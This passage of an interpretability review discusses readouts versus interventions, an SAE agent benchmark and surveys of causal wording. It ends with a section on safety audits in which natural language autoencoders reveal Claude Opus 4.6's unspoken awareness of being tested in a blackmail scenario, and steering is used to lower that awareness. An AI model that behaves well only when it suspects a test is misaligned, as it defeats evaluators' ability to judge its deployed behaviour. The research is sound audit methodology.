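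A better idea is to convert the readout into the units of the effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested the obvious conversion. They fitted a line predicting the model's output from a feature's activation on ordinary prompts, then multiplied its slope by the size of a planned intervention. The product is the change in output that the intervention would cause if the correlation were entirely causal.

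They also proved that, in general, no calculation from undisturbed runs can recover the true change. The toy network's unused copy B′ is a simple example, because a probe on B′ would predict an effect that changing B′ doesn't have. The proof covers any intervention that pushes activations in a direction in which they never vary during undisturbed runs. Networks that behave identically on every ordinary prompt can respond to such a push with an increase or decrease of any size.

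In the experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions, partly because Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven points can vary in no more than ten directions. A larger set of prompts would cover more of the space.

The conversion did badly on real models. For features chosen by the size of the probe's slope, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of a small steering step, depending on the model. The signs were unreliable too, so dividing every slope by a few hundred would not fix the conversion. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17% to 35% of cases, while a gradient estimate did so in 91% to 97%. Some of the probe's misses were predictions of no change. It read only the last token position, and many of the features fired elsewhere.

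### A leaderboard that averages three scores

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, rank AI agents by an average of this kind. Each agent searches a dictionary of 131,072 SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing. There are 20 tasks, and each has an expert reference feature for comparison. The submitted feature gets three scores:

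- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on texts about the concept. If r_f is its average position in that order and r_exp is the expert feature's, the score is 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp).
- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates those texts from others. It is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), with a minimum of zero.
- **Steering** comes from adding the feature's direction while the model answers unrelated prompts. A language model rates how much of the concept appears, from 0 to 4. The score is the gain over ordinary answers or over a random direction, whichever is rated higher, as a percentage of the four points.

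The overall score is the plain mean of the three, so readouts make up two-thirds of it. These are the results for four of the ten agents:

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall | Place on steering | Place overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 | 9 | 6 |
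| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 | 3 | 7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score is (51.65 + 90.03 + 30.16) / 3 = 57.28. Sol is seventh overall and Kimi K3 is first, although they are almost level on steering. Rank accounts for 7.55 points of the 8.54-point gap between their overall scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash finishes above Sol even though its features steered nearly eight points worse.

Rank has this much influence because of its scale. It can run from 0 to 200, while the other two stop at 100, and the ten agents' Rank scores span 28 points, compared with about 10 for Activation and 11 for Steering. Halving every Rank score would be no more or less correct, but it would give all three the same maximum and move Sol above Gemini.

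On the Portuguese task, one of Sol's features separated Portuguese texts from the rest perfectly and scored 88.75 on steering, slightly above the expert feature's 85.00. But its average position in the activation order was 642.6, compared with 13 for the expert feature, so its Rank was 100 × 26 / 655.6 = 3.97. This lowered its overall score to 64.24, compared with the expert feature's 95.00, even though someone who wanted the model to answer in Portuguese would do about as well with either feature.

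Tan and colleagues defend the composite as a default summary for the leaderboard. They say the individual measures reflect complementary aspects of a feature's quality, and they report each one, with its own ranking, in the same table as the overall score. They also present the agents' weakness in steering as a main finding. The best agent scored 31.47 on steering, far below the expert features' 57.75, but on Activation the best agent came within about six points of the expert features.

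This is a reasonable defence for people who read the whole table, but it doesn't help those who see only the ranking of the agents. The paper itself sometimes treats the composite as a single ability, as when it reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between the overall score and a general index of model intelligence. For the same four models, the correlation was 1.0 for Activation and 0.4 for Steering. The overall figure therefore describes neither ability, though four models are too few to establish any of these correlations.

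The steering rankings are uncertain because the top three agents are within 1.3 points of each other, and their scores varied between runs by a standard deviation of 2 to 3.4 points. Sol seems about as good as the leaders at finding features that steer, and clearly worse at finding prominent ones.

### Precise readouts outweigh imprecise interventions

Statisticians who combine studies usually give each one a weight of 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. This works well if all the studies estimate the same quantity and their results differ only by chance.

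Suppose a researcher expresses a readout and an effect in the same units, as slopes. On ordinary runs, the output is 0.80 higher for each extra unit of a feature's activation, with a standard error of 0.02. When the researcher raises the activation by one unit, the output rises by only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10. The weights are 1/0.02² = 2,500 and 1/0.10² = 100, so the pooled slope is

(2,500 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.10) / 2,600 ≈ 0.77

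The pooled result has a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.81, which excludes every value in the intervention's own interval of −0.10 to 0.30.

This imbalance will be common, because one ordinary run records the activation of every feature at every token position, while each intervention needs its own run. Collecting ten times as many ordinary runs would move the pooled slope to 0.80, even further from the measured effect. A random-effects model, which allows for real differences between studies, gives about 0.46. That is close to the midpoint between estimates of two different quantities, and no intervention on this feature would be expected to produce it.

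A simple model in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the readout should count when its bias is unknown. An experiment measures the true effect θ plus noise. Observational study j measures θ + b_j plus noise, where b_j is its bias. If b_j could be anything, every observational result is compatible with every value of θ, so the study gets no weight and the best estimate remains the experiment's 0.10.

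Having many observational studies helps if their biases average out to zero, but there is rarely a good reason to assume they do. Fifty probes that all respond to the secret in the prompt will be wrong in the same direction. The alternative is to estimate the average bias from the same studies. Wu and colleagues show that the estimate of θ then still equals the experiment's, but its calculated uncertainty shrinks with every study added, so the researcher becomes more confident without learning anything.

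### Testing only the features that look promising

Even a file that keeps the columns separate can mislead if the features with measured effects are unusual. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a typical example. Its SAEs have 6,144 or 8,192 features, between 605 and 1,453 of them pass a first screen, and the researchers test 150, or about 2% of the dictionary. They select features on one part of the data and test them on another, so a feature selected by luck doesn't keep that advantage. The results still describe only features that passed the screen, which may differ from the rest of the dictionary.

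If researchers test only features with a probe accuracy above 0.90, nobody can learn from the file whether features at 0.60 have larger effects. This is plausible, since Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by their observational importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

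Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured the bias that selection can cause. They used attribution patching to estimate the effects of thousands of neurons, then patched 256 neurons per layer to get their exact effects. For neuron i, the error of the estimate is

e_i = Δ_i − g_i

where Δ_i is the exact effect and g_i is the estimate. They wanted to use the errors of the patched neurons to correct the estimates for all the others.

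When the researchers patched only the neurons with the largest estimates and shifted every other estimate by the median error, accuracy got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On the names task in Gemma-2-9B, the shift raised the average error to 1.93 times its original value. Neurons with large estimates have unusual errors, which poorly predict the errors of other neurons. The researchers then used part of the same budget to patch a sample spread evenly over small and large estimates. Correcting with that sample reduced the error on Gemma's three tasks by 17% to 26%.

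Readout columns have gaps too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies automatic explanation scores, notes that the choice of text collection determines which features researchers can score, which introduces a small selection bias. For instance, a collection of English news will contain few useful examples for a Turkish feature, however important that feature is to the model.

### Blanks stored as zeros

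Untested features become a bigger problem when software fills their empty effect fields with zeros. Suppose that ten features all have the same true effect, 0.20, so probe accuracy has nothing to do with effect size. A researcher tests the three with the highest accuracy and stores zero for the other seven:

| Features | Probe accuracy | True effect | Stored effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tested | 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.20 each | 0.20 each |
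| Seven untested | 0.70, 0.68, 0.66, 0.64, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.20 each | 0 each |

The correlation between accuracy and stored effect is 0.97, but it comes entirely from the decision about which features to test. A later user would wrongly conclude that probes are excellent at finding causally important features. The average stored effect is also too low, at 0.06 instead of 0.20.

Deleting the untested rows removes the false zeros but leaves the selection problem. Testing a few features at random helps more, because it reveals what the screen is missing. Patching random subsets of components, as Kramár and colleagues do, is more useful still. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't, which gives their bound on missed effects. A dataset could then describe a component as "untested, effect below 0.01 with 99% confidence",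 which is much more useful than a zero. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, but sometimes they don't, as with the attention heads in the names task.

### When the two can be combined

Outside interpretability, statisticians often add observational records to a small randomised trial to get a more precise estimate. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2024), in *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, review the methods and the assumptions behind them. Applied to a network, the main conditions would be:

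- **The same estimand.** Both sources must provide an estimate of one defined quantity, such as the average change in the rate of lying when a feature goes to zero. Probe accuracy fails this condition immediately.
- **One version of the treatment.** Setting a feature to zero and replacing it with its value from another prompt are different treatments.
- **Comparability.** After adjusting for recorded differences between the two sets of prompts, the same intervention should have the same average effect in both.
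- **Ignorability.** Among prompts that match on everything the researcher adjusted for, the feature's activation must be as good as random, and every value of interest must sometimes occur.

Ignorability is very hard to satisfy in a network. If the researcher adjusts for one property of the prompt, such as whether it mentions a secret, the rest of the prompt can still affect both the activation and the output. Adjusting for the entire prompt removes that confounding, but the prompt also determines the activation, which leaves no variation in the activation to learn from.

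Researchers cannot tell from observational data alone whether comparability or ignorability holds. Comparing the data with an experiment can reveal a violation, but not which condition failed. Some researchers test whether the observational and interventional estimates differ, and pool them only if the difference is not statistically significant. Pooling is most tempting when there are few interventions, but Lin and colleagues warn that this test works badly when the experiment is small. In the example with slopes of 0.80 and 0.10, the test would easily detect the difference. With a twenty-fifth as many interventions, the effect's standard error would be about 0.50, and the gap of 0.70 would no longer be significant. The researcher would then pool the estimates and report a slope of 0.80.

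The best rule would be to pool when the bias is small compared with the experiment's noise, and otherwise to use the experiment alone. This rule, set out in *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026), requires knowing roughly how large the bias is. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) shows that without good reason to think the bias is small, no method can guarantee valid confidence intervals that are shorter than the experiment's by more than a constant factor.

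One way to estimate the bias is to take readouts where the true effect is known to be zero. Wu and colleagues call these calibration studies. Suppose the readout slopes of many features with no effect average 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Subtracting 0.65 from the readout in the example leaves 0.15, with an uncertainty of about 0.20. It is now legitimate to pool the readout with the intervention, which gives an estimate of 0.11 but only reduces the standard error from 0.10 to 0.09.

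Some effects in a transformer are zero by construction. For example, a feature in the last layer's MLP at an earlier token position cannot influence the next-token prediction at the final position, because no attention step remains to carry it there. But the method also requires that the bias of these features follow the same distribution as the bias of the features under study, and this may well be false. Finding better calibration features would mean ablating many candidates, and ablating the feature of interest would usually be simpler.

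Derived attributions are much better suited to pooling, because they estimate the same quantity that the intervention measures. Zhang and colleagues wanted the average effect of each attention head over many prompts on a factual task. They corrected the derived estimates using exact measurements from a few other prompts, which reduced the error by 75% to 79%. Across all the tasks they tried, using those exact measurements alone would have given about 6 to 15 times as much error as the corrected estimates. On the names task in one model, however, the correction raised the error by 52%. The researchers think this was due to selection, because they had again measured the components with the largest estimates.

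Readouts can also suggest which features to test, without entering the final number. Guo and colleagues endorse this use, although their results favour gradients for the final ranking. In each of 28 combinations of model and task, they looked for the feature with the largest steering effect among candidates selected by an observational score. The gradient estimate ranked that feature first 16 times, the observational score three times and the size of the probe's slope once. A sensible procedure is therefore to find candidates with readouts, rank them by gradient, intervene on the top-ranked ones and a random sample of the others, and report only the interventional results as effects.

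### Medicine's rule on mixing studies

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, because patients who choose a treatment usually differ from those who don't. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence and a handbook for its reviewers. In the handbook chapter *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024) recommend that reviewers not combine randomised trials and non-randomised studies in one meta-analysis.

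Their main reason is that studies with different designs have different biases, so their results will differ systematically. They also warn that one very large but poor study can dominate several smaller, better ones, as the readout did in the slope example. Such a study's confidence interval reflects only sampling error, so it is too narrow by an unknown amount. Even when studies agree, the same bias may affect all of them.

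Reeves and colleagues also point out that two studies may seem to address the same question when they don't. A study of whether people who eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day are healthier doesn't test whether a campaign to promote that diet improves health. A probe and a steering experiment for "deception" differ in a similar way.

The handbook allows reviewers to use non-randomised studies, which can be the best evidence on rare or long-term harms that trials often miss, and on interventions, such as new laws, that nobody can randomise. Reviewers should analyse these studies separately and, if they differ too much, chart each result without a combined estimate. A review of circumcision and HIV infection did this, with cohort, cross-sectional and case-control studies in separate groups. The chapter also discourages the bare label "observational", because people use it in different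 ways, and asks reviewers to record specific features of each study's design.

Not everyone accepts such a strict separation, and many published reviews pool the two. Supporters argue that pooling gives larger samples and includes patients whom trials leave out. The argument is strongest for rare diseases, which may never have enough patients for a large trial. Lin and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs for Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder, using both trial and real-world data. The European Medicines Agency gave accelerated approval to a drug for a rare skin cancer after a study compared treated patients with patients in earlier health records. But when Lin and colleagues simulated data-fusion methods, they found that greater potential gains in precision generally came with greater risk from bias.

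The case for separate analysis is stronger in interpretability than in medicine, at least for the features that end up in a paper's conclusions. The critics have a good case when the missing trial would be impossible or unethical, but in interpretability the missing experiment is usually a few more runs of a model the researcher already has. Compute is a real obstacle for the millions of other features, but a gradient estimate with a tested correction is a better substitute for the experiment than a probe's accuracy.

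## Surveys of how papers word their causal claims

A paper can blur observational and interventional evidence by reporting a probe's accuracy as proof that a model "encodes" something, even if it pools no numbers. Two position papers from 2026 survey how interpretability researchers state causal claims. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions that such claims rest on.

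### Matching verbs to methods

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers, dating from 2021 to 2026. Each claim has two scores from 1 to 3, which follow the levels of the causal ladder. The method score is the highest level that the method can support, and the wording score is the level that the sentence asserts. These are some of the entries in their coding guide:

| Level | Methods | Wording |
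|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probing, attention maps, lists of the features that fire | "is decodable from", "correlates with", "predicts", "activates on" |
| 2 | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "mediates", "causally affects", "is sufficient for" |
| 3 | Tests of necessity, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "controls", "the circuit" |

The gap between the two is

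gap = max(0, wording level − method level)

For a probing result, the gap is 0 if the paper says that the probe's target "is decodable from" layer 6, and 2 if it says that layer 6 "encodes" the target. For a patching result, the gap is 0 if the paper says that a head "mediates" the behaviour, and 1 if it says that the head "performs" the task.

One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method score. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap between wording and evidence, 76 had a gap of one level and 23 had a gap of two. So 53.5% of these 185 claims were worded above the level of their evidence (95% interval about 44% to 63%), and 12.4% were two levels above it.

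Most of the one-level gaps came from interventions, typically patching experiments that the paper described as revealing a mechanism. That is a different problem from presenting a correlation as a cause. A two-level gap can occur only when the method is observational. Only 36 of the claims relied on observational methods, and 23 of those, nearly two-thirds, had a two-level gap. This is the survey's most relevant result for concerns about readouts, though it comes from a small part of the sample.

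### How much depends on the verb list

The figure of 23 depends heavily on the decision to put "encodes" and "represents" at level 3. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from", and their checklist for writers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. A probing paper that says "encodes" therefore has the largest possible gap under the coding guide but would have none under the checklist.

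Other coding decisions are debatable too. The guide treats "necessary" as one level too strong for an ablation result, yet the documentation for *reward-lens* describes noising as a measure of necessity, so a researcher who followed that usage would have counted as overstating the evidence. The guide also treats "the circuit" as a claim that only one circuit exists, although the writer may mean only the one that the paper found. When Joshi and colleagues recoded 12 claims that had counted as overstated only because of a definite article or a conventional verb, the overall rate fell to 47.0%.

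They also scored hedged claims as unhedged, so "may encode" has the same level as "encodes", because they wanted to measure what someone skimming the paper could take away from it, whatever its authors believed. The rule probably had little effect on the total, since the annotation notes mention an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with gaps. A qualification elsewhere in the paper didn't change the score either. If a paper says "the circuit" in its abstract and says on page 9 that there may be others, the claim still has a gap.

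The average rate varied with the type of paper:

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating stored knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied and production work | 7 | 35% |

Joshi and colleagues link the high rate for circuits to verbs that describe a component's function, such as "moves" and "inhibits". Applied papers more often report how well a system works. Joshi and colleagues cite a paper on using probes in production as an example of good wording. It says that probes "fail to generalise", which describes performance and needs no claim about mechanisms. Some rows contain three to seven papers, so the order of the lower four types could easily change in another sample.

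Space limits in abstracts don't seem to explain the strong wording. The rate was 53.3% for claims in abstracts (72 of 135) and 52.9% for claims elsewhere (27 of 51). But so few claims came from outside abstracts that these counts are also compatible with a real difference of 15 percentage points in either direction.

Strong wording can accompany strong evidence. Joshi and colleagues calibrated their scoring partly on a paper that described its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. They considered this wording up to two levels too strong, but several groups had independently replicated the paper's findings. The gap rate measures how far a sentence could mislead a reader who takes it at face value, and they say nobody should cite it as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

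### Language models did the scoring

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the papers, extracted the claims and scored them. People defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples that guided the model, and set up a check of 43 claims from 12 papers against the original texts. About one in six of these claims needed correcting. Most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the model had overlooked an intervention and scored the method as observational, which can make a paper seem to claim more than its method supports when it doesn't. If the model made this mistake at the same rate in the unchecked claims, they contain about seven more cases.

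Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, score the same 186 claims from a fixed prompt. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Before seeing the data, they had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method level but only 0.56 for the wording level. All seven models chose the same wording level for only about a third of the claims.

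The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 as the annotator to 65.6% with Mistral Large. With Opus 4.5, the share was 41.9%, almost 12 points lower than in the first round. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the first round's use of search tools, repeated refinement and human oversight. They describe 47% to 54% as the robust range, but this covers only their choices about conventional wording, and the results varied much more between annotators.

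The seven rates average 51%, so "roughly half" fairly summarizes how language models score these claims under this coding guide. The result would be more convincing if people had also scored the claims. Joshi and colleagues point out that all the models were trained on interpretability papers, so the models could agree with each other and still share the same bias.

The description of the data files lists "57 annotated papers plus 7 excluded", but the rest of the paper gives the number as 50. The analysis almost certainly used 50, because the papers in the breakdown by type add up to 50 and the stated average of 3.7 claims per paper matches 186 claims divided by 50. Dividing by 57 would give 3.3. The file probably has 57 rows, seven of which are the excluded papers.

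### Looking for unstated assumptions

A paper can choose its verbs carefully and still leave out what a reader needs in order to judge a causal claim. Lin and Liu concentrate on identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured result supports a particular causal conclusion. For activation patching, they list three:

- The patched components include every pathway responsible for the behaviour.
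- The patch does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- The metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

The three-value network that Makelov and colleagues built violates the second assumption, because the patch works by switching on a value that is normally zero. SAE features may be just one of many ways to divide up a model's activations, though researchers commonly assume they are the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues that casts doubt on this assumption. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

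For their first audit, Lin and Liu chose ten papers to cover four areas of research, and a single coder examined them. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have falsified an assumption, and three included a partial sensitivity analysis.

The coder also looked for validation-metric substitution, Lin and Liu's term for offering a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions under which the score would support it. For example, a faithfulness of 0.75 on *MIB* means that a circuit preserves most of a behaviour under a certain kind of patching, but another circuit in the model might do as well. Five of the ten papers made this substitution and three partly did. The two that didn't, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were both critiques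 of interpretability methods.

In the second audit, two human coders independently reviewed 30 papers, but they saw only each paper's title, abstract, area, venue and year. Again, they found no section on identification assumptions. Lin and Liu count this as confirming the first result, but the coders could not have found a section in the main text, so a count of zero was practically guaranteed. The ten papers are therefore still the only evidence on this point. Even if those had been a random sample, as many as a quarter of all papers could have such a section and zero out of ten would still be a plausible result.

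The coders disagreed about substitution in some papers. The count is 19 of 30 papers if each disputed paper gets the more lenient of its two labels, and 26 if it gets the harsher one. Coding from abstracts probably raises both counts, because an abstract usually has room for a headline score but not for the assumptions behind it.

Cohen's kappa, which like alpha is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed assumptions. Another person recoded the 30 records, and their agreement with the lenient labels was even lower, at 0.25 and 0.08. One of the paper's authors also coded 20 of the abstracts without looking at the earlier labels, and found substitution in 16 but agreed with the lenient label on only 13.

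Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because coders would agree more if papers stated their assumptions clearly. Unclear papers may be part of the explanation, but vague coding rules would also produce disagreement, and so would asking coders to judge a paper's assumptions from its abstract. Lin and Liu would presumably also have claimed support if the coders had agreed that no paper disclosed its assumptions.

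Even under the lenient rule, the coders found substitution in all six SAE papers and all three on causal abstraction, but in only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching illusions have made researchers who use activation patching more careful. This is plausible, though each group contains very few papers.

### What the two surveys can show

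The surveys measure different failings, and a paper can have either without the other. Suppose a paper reports that ablating a head lowers the preference for the correct name by 0.3 logits, and says that the head "causally affects" the answer. Joshi and colleagues would find no gap between the claim and the evidence, but Lin and Liu would still ask which assumptions justify a claim about the circuit. Another paper might list its assumptions in full but overclaim by writing that a probe shows what the model "represents".

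Only the survey by Joshi and colleagues separates observational from interventional methods. Lin and Liu's audit can't show how often researchers present a correlation as a cause, because a paper with careful interventions can fail it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* failed even though Templeton and colleagues separated claims about when a feature fires from claims about what it does, and tested the latter by steering the model.

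Neither survey estimates how common these problems are across the field. Joshi and colleagues chose papers to span the main methods, without formal stratified sampling, and Lin and Liu say they chose theirs to support an argument. Lin and Liu named each paper and released the evidence for its coding, which makes their codings easier to dispute. Joshi and colleagues released anonymised scores and withheld the list of papers so that the papers' authors could first review their scores.

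Health researchers have run a similar survey with people doing all of the coding. Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared*, recruited 21 reviewers trained in causal inference. Two assessed each study independently and a third made the final decision. They judged the causal language too strong in 34% of 50 academic studies and in 48% of the media articles about them. The 34% is not comparable with the 53.5% in interpretability, because the reviewers judged each study's design as a whole instead of scoring it from a list of verbs, and because the sample consisted of the health studies shared most on social media. But the method would suit interpretability, where a group of that size could manage 186 claims.

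### Do readers take the stronger meaning?

Both surveys matter mainly if strong wording misleads readers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) write in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that readers often take terms from misalignment research as claims about causes and mechanisms, even when the methods only establish how a model behaves. They give examples of overinterpretation but no data on readers. No published study appears to have tested whether researchers or safety auditors draw different conclusions from "is decodable from" and "encodes".

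The closest work on interpretability records is *DECODE* (2026), which observed experts as they judged explanations of SAE features. When the activating texts were ambiguous, the experts relied on what the automatic explanations had in common. One expert couldn't find a concept in a feature's examples and took the candidate "careful examination of records" from the explanations. The expert then reread the examples, found several mismatches, and marked the feature as needing revision. So a label can influence an expert's first reading, but the expert can correct that reading when the underlying texts are available. The study covered what features respond to and did not ask the experts what the features cause.

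In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers descriptions of brain activity and asked whether it "represented" a stimulus, "responded to" it, "processed" it and so on. The participants were unsure what counts as representing and preferred causal descriptions such as "responding". If interpretability researchers are equally unsure, "represents" has no settled meaning that would let a coding guide place it at level 1 or level 3.

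Replacing a strong verb with a weaker one may not help. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) showed 142 people, mostly academic psychologists, abstracts of two invented non-experimental studies. In one version, early reading skills "cause" later test scores, and in the other they "predict" them. Both versions ended by recommending extra teaching, which makes sense only if the relationship is causal. Readers rated the quality of the "predict" version 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale and thought it supported the recommendation at least as well. Fifty-three of the 142 believed that both abstracts they read used explicitly causal language.

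An interpretability paper could have the same effect by reporting that a feature "predicts" deception and then recommending that developers suppress it. The cautious verb might make the study look more rigorous, but the recommendation would still imply that the feature causes deception.

Explaining an observational result can also lead readers to take it as causal. Myint, Leek and Jager (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, ran a randomised experiment in an online statistics course. Adding an explanation of why smoking and cancer might be related raised the share of students who read an observational result as causal by 15.2 percentage points, and the effect appeared again in a second course. Interpretability papers often follow a probe result with an explanation of what the model is doing, which could have the same effect on readers.

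Other wording seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had members of the public read articles that described AI systems in either human or plain terms. The 718 participants who read one of these versions changed their views on matters such as losing control of AI by about the same amount, whichever version they read. Articles that warned of disaster did shift opinions, so the experiment could detect a change. But it measured opinions about AI in general, which are very different from judgements about what one feature does.

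Researchers could easily test this directly by showing auditors the same probe result described with different verbs, then asking how much they expect the model's behaviour to change if someone ablates the feature. Researchers could then do the ablation and score the predictions against the measured effect, which wasn't possible with the psychologists' invented studies.

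## Evidence from model internals in safety audits

The difference between observational and interventional evidence matters more to safety auditors than to most readers, because their conclusions help a developer decide whether to release a model. Auditors put the model through test scenarios, read the transcripts and sometimes inspect its activations. Anthropic publishes many of its audit findings in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Some findings about internals are readouts and others come from interventions. The kind an auditor needs depends on the decision.

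### How a natural language autoencoder describes an activation

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a single activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the method from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

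1. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token. It writes a description, z.
2. The activation reconstructor receives only z and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training compares the two vectors. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

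This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short passages. They had prompted Claude to describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. They acknowledge that this builds unknown biases into the descriptions.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

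FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Training on the summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA description is a readout, because the model under study runs undisturbed and the verbalizer works from a copy of its activation. A high FVE shows that the text captures much of the information in the activation, but the model may not use that information. Squared distance counts every direction equally, whether or not a later layer uses it. In the toy network, the verbalizer would get as much reward for reporting feature A, which has no effect, as for reporting feature B.

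The verbalizer can also make things up, which a probe is much less able to do. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model suspects.

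### Unspoken awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test. However, the NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

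If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the readout on many more transcripts. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had a grader read the NLA description of each token, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test.

On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as showing awareness of being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Of 50 transcripts of ordinary use, taken from Anthropic's own coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

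The researchers treat that 4% as an approximate noise floor. But two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a 6% rate in an evaluation can't be distinguished from the rate in ordinary use. The any-of-50 rule also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware.

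Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed level in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The researchers computed a steering vector by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a matched prompt stating that the model is being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, NLA-measured awareness rose when they added this vector and fell when they subtracted it.

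In the steering experiment, the researchers intervene on the model, but the outcome they measure is another readout. The result is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something related to testing, but it doesn't show whether the thing they respond to changes how the model treats Kyle. If the NLA read activations that still contained the added direction, part of the change in its descriptions would show only that it can detect what the researchers added.

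The Opus 4.6 audit also included steering, which subtracted the direction at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested even before steering. On the other three, both the NLA measure and the model's written references to testing fell steadily as the strength increased. The fall in written references is an effect on the model's output, but only on what it writes about tests.

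Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, but the rates are useful only for comparisons. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected less awareness than the model stated openly, and even tokens right beside an open statement had descriptions that didn't mention awareness. A description that shows no awareness is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

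### From a description to a cause

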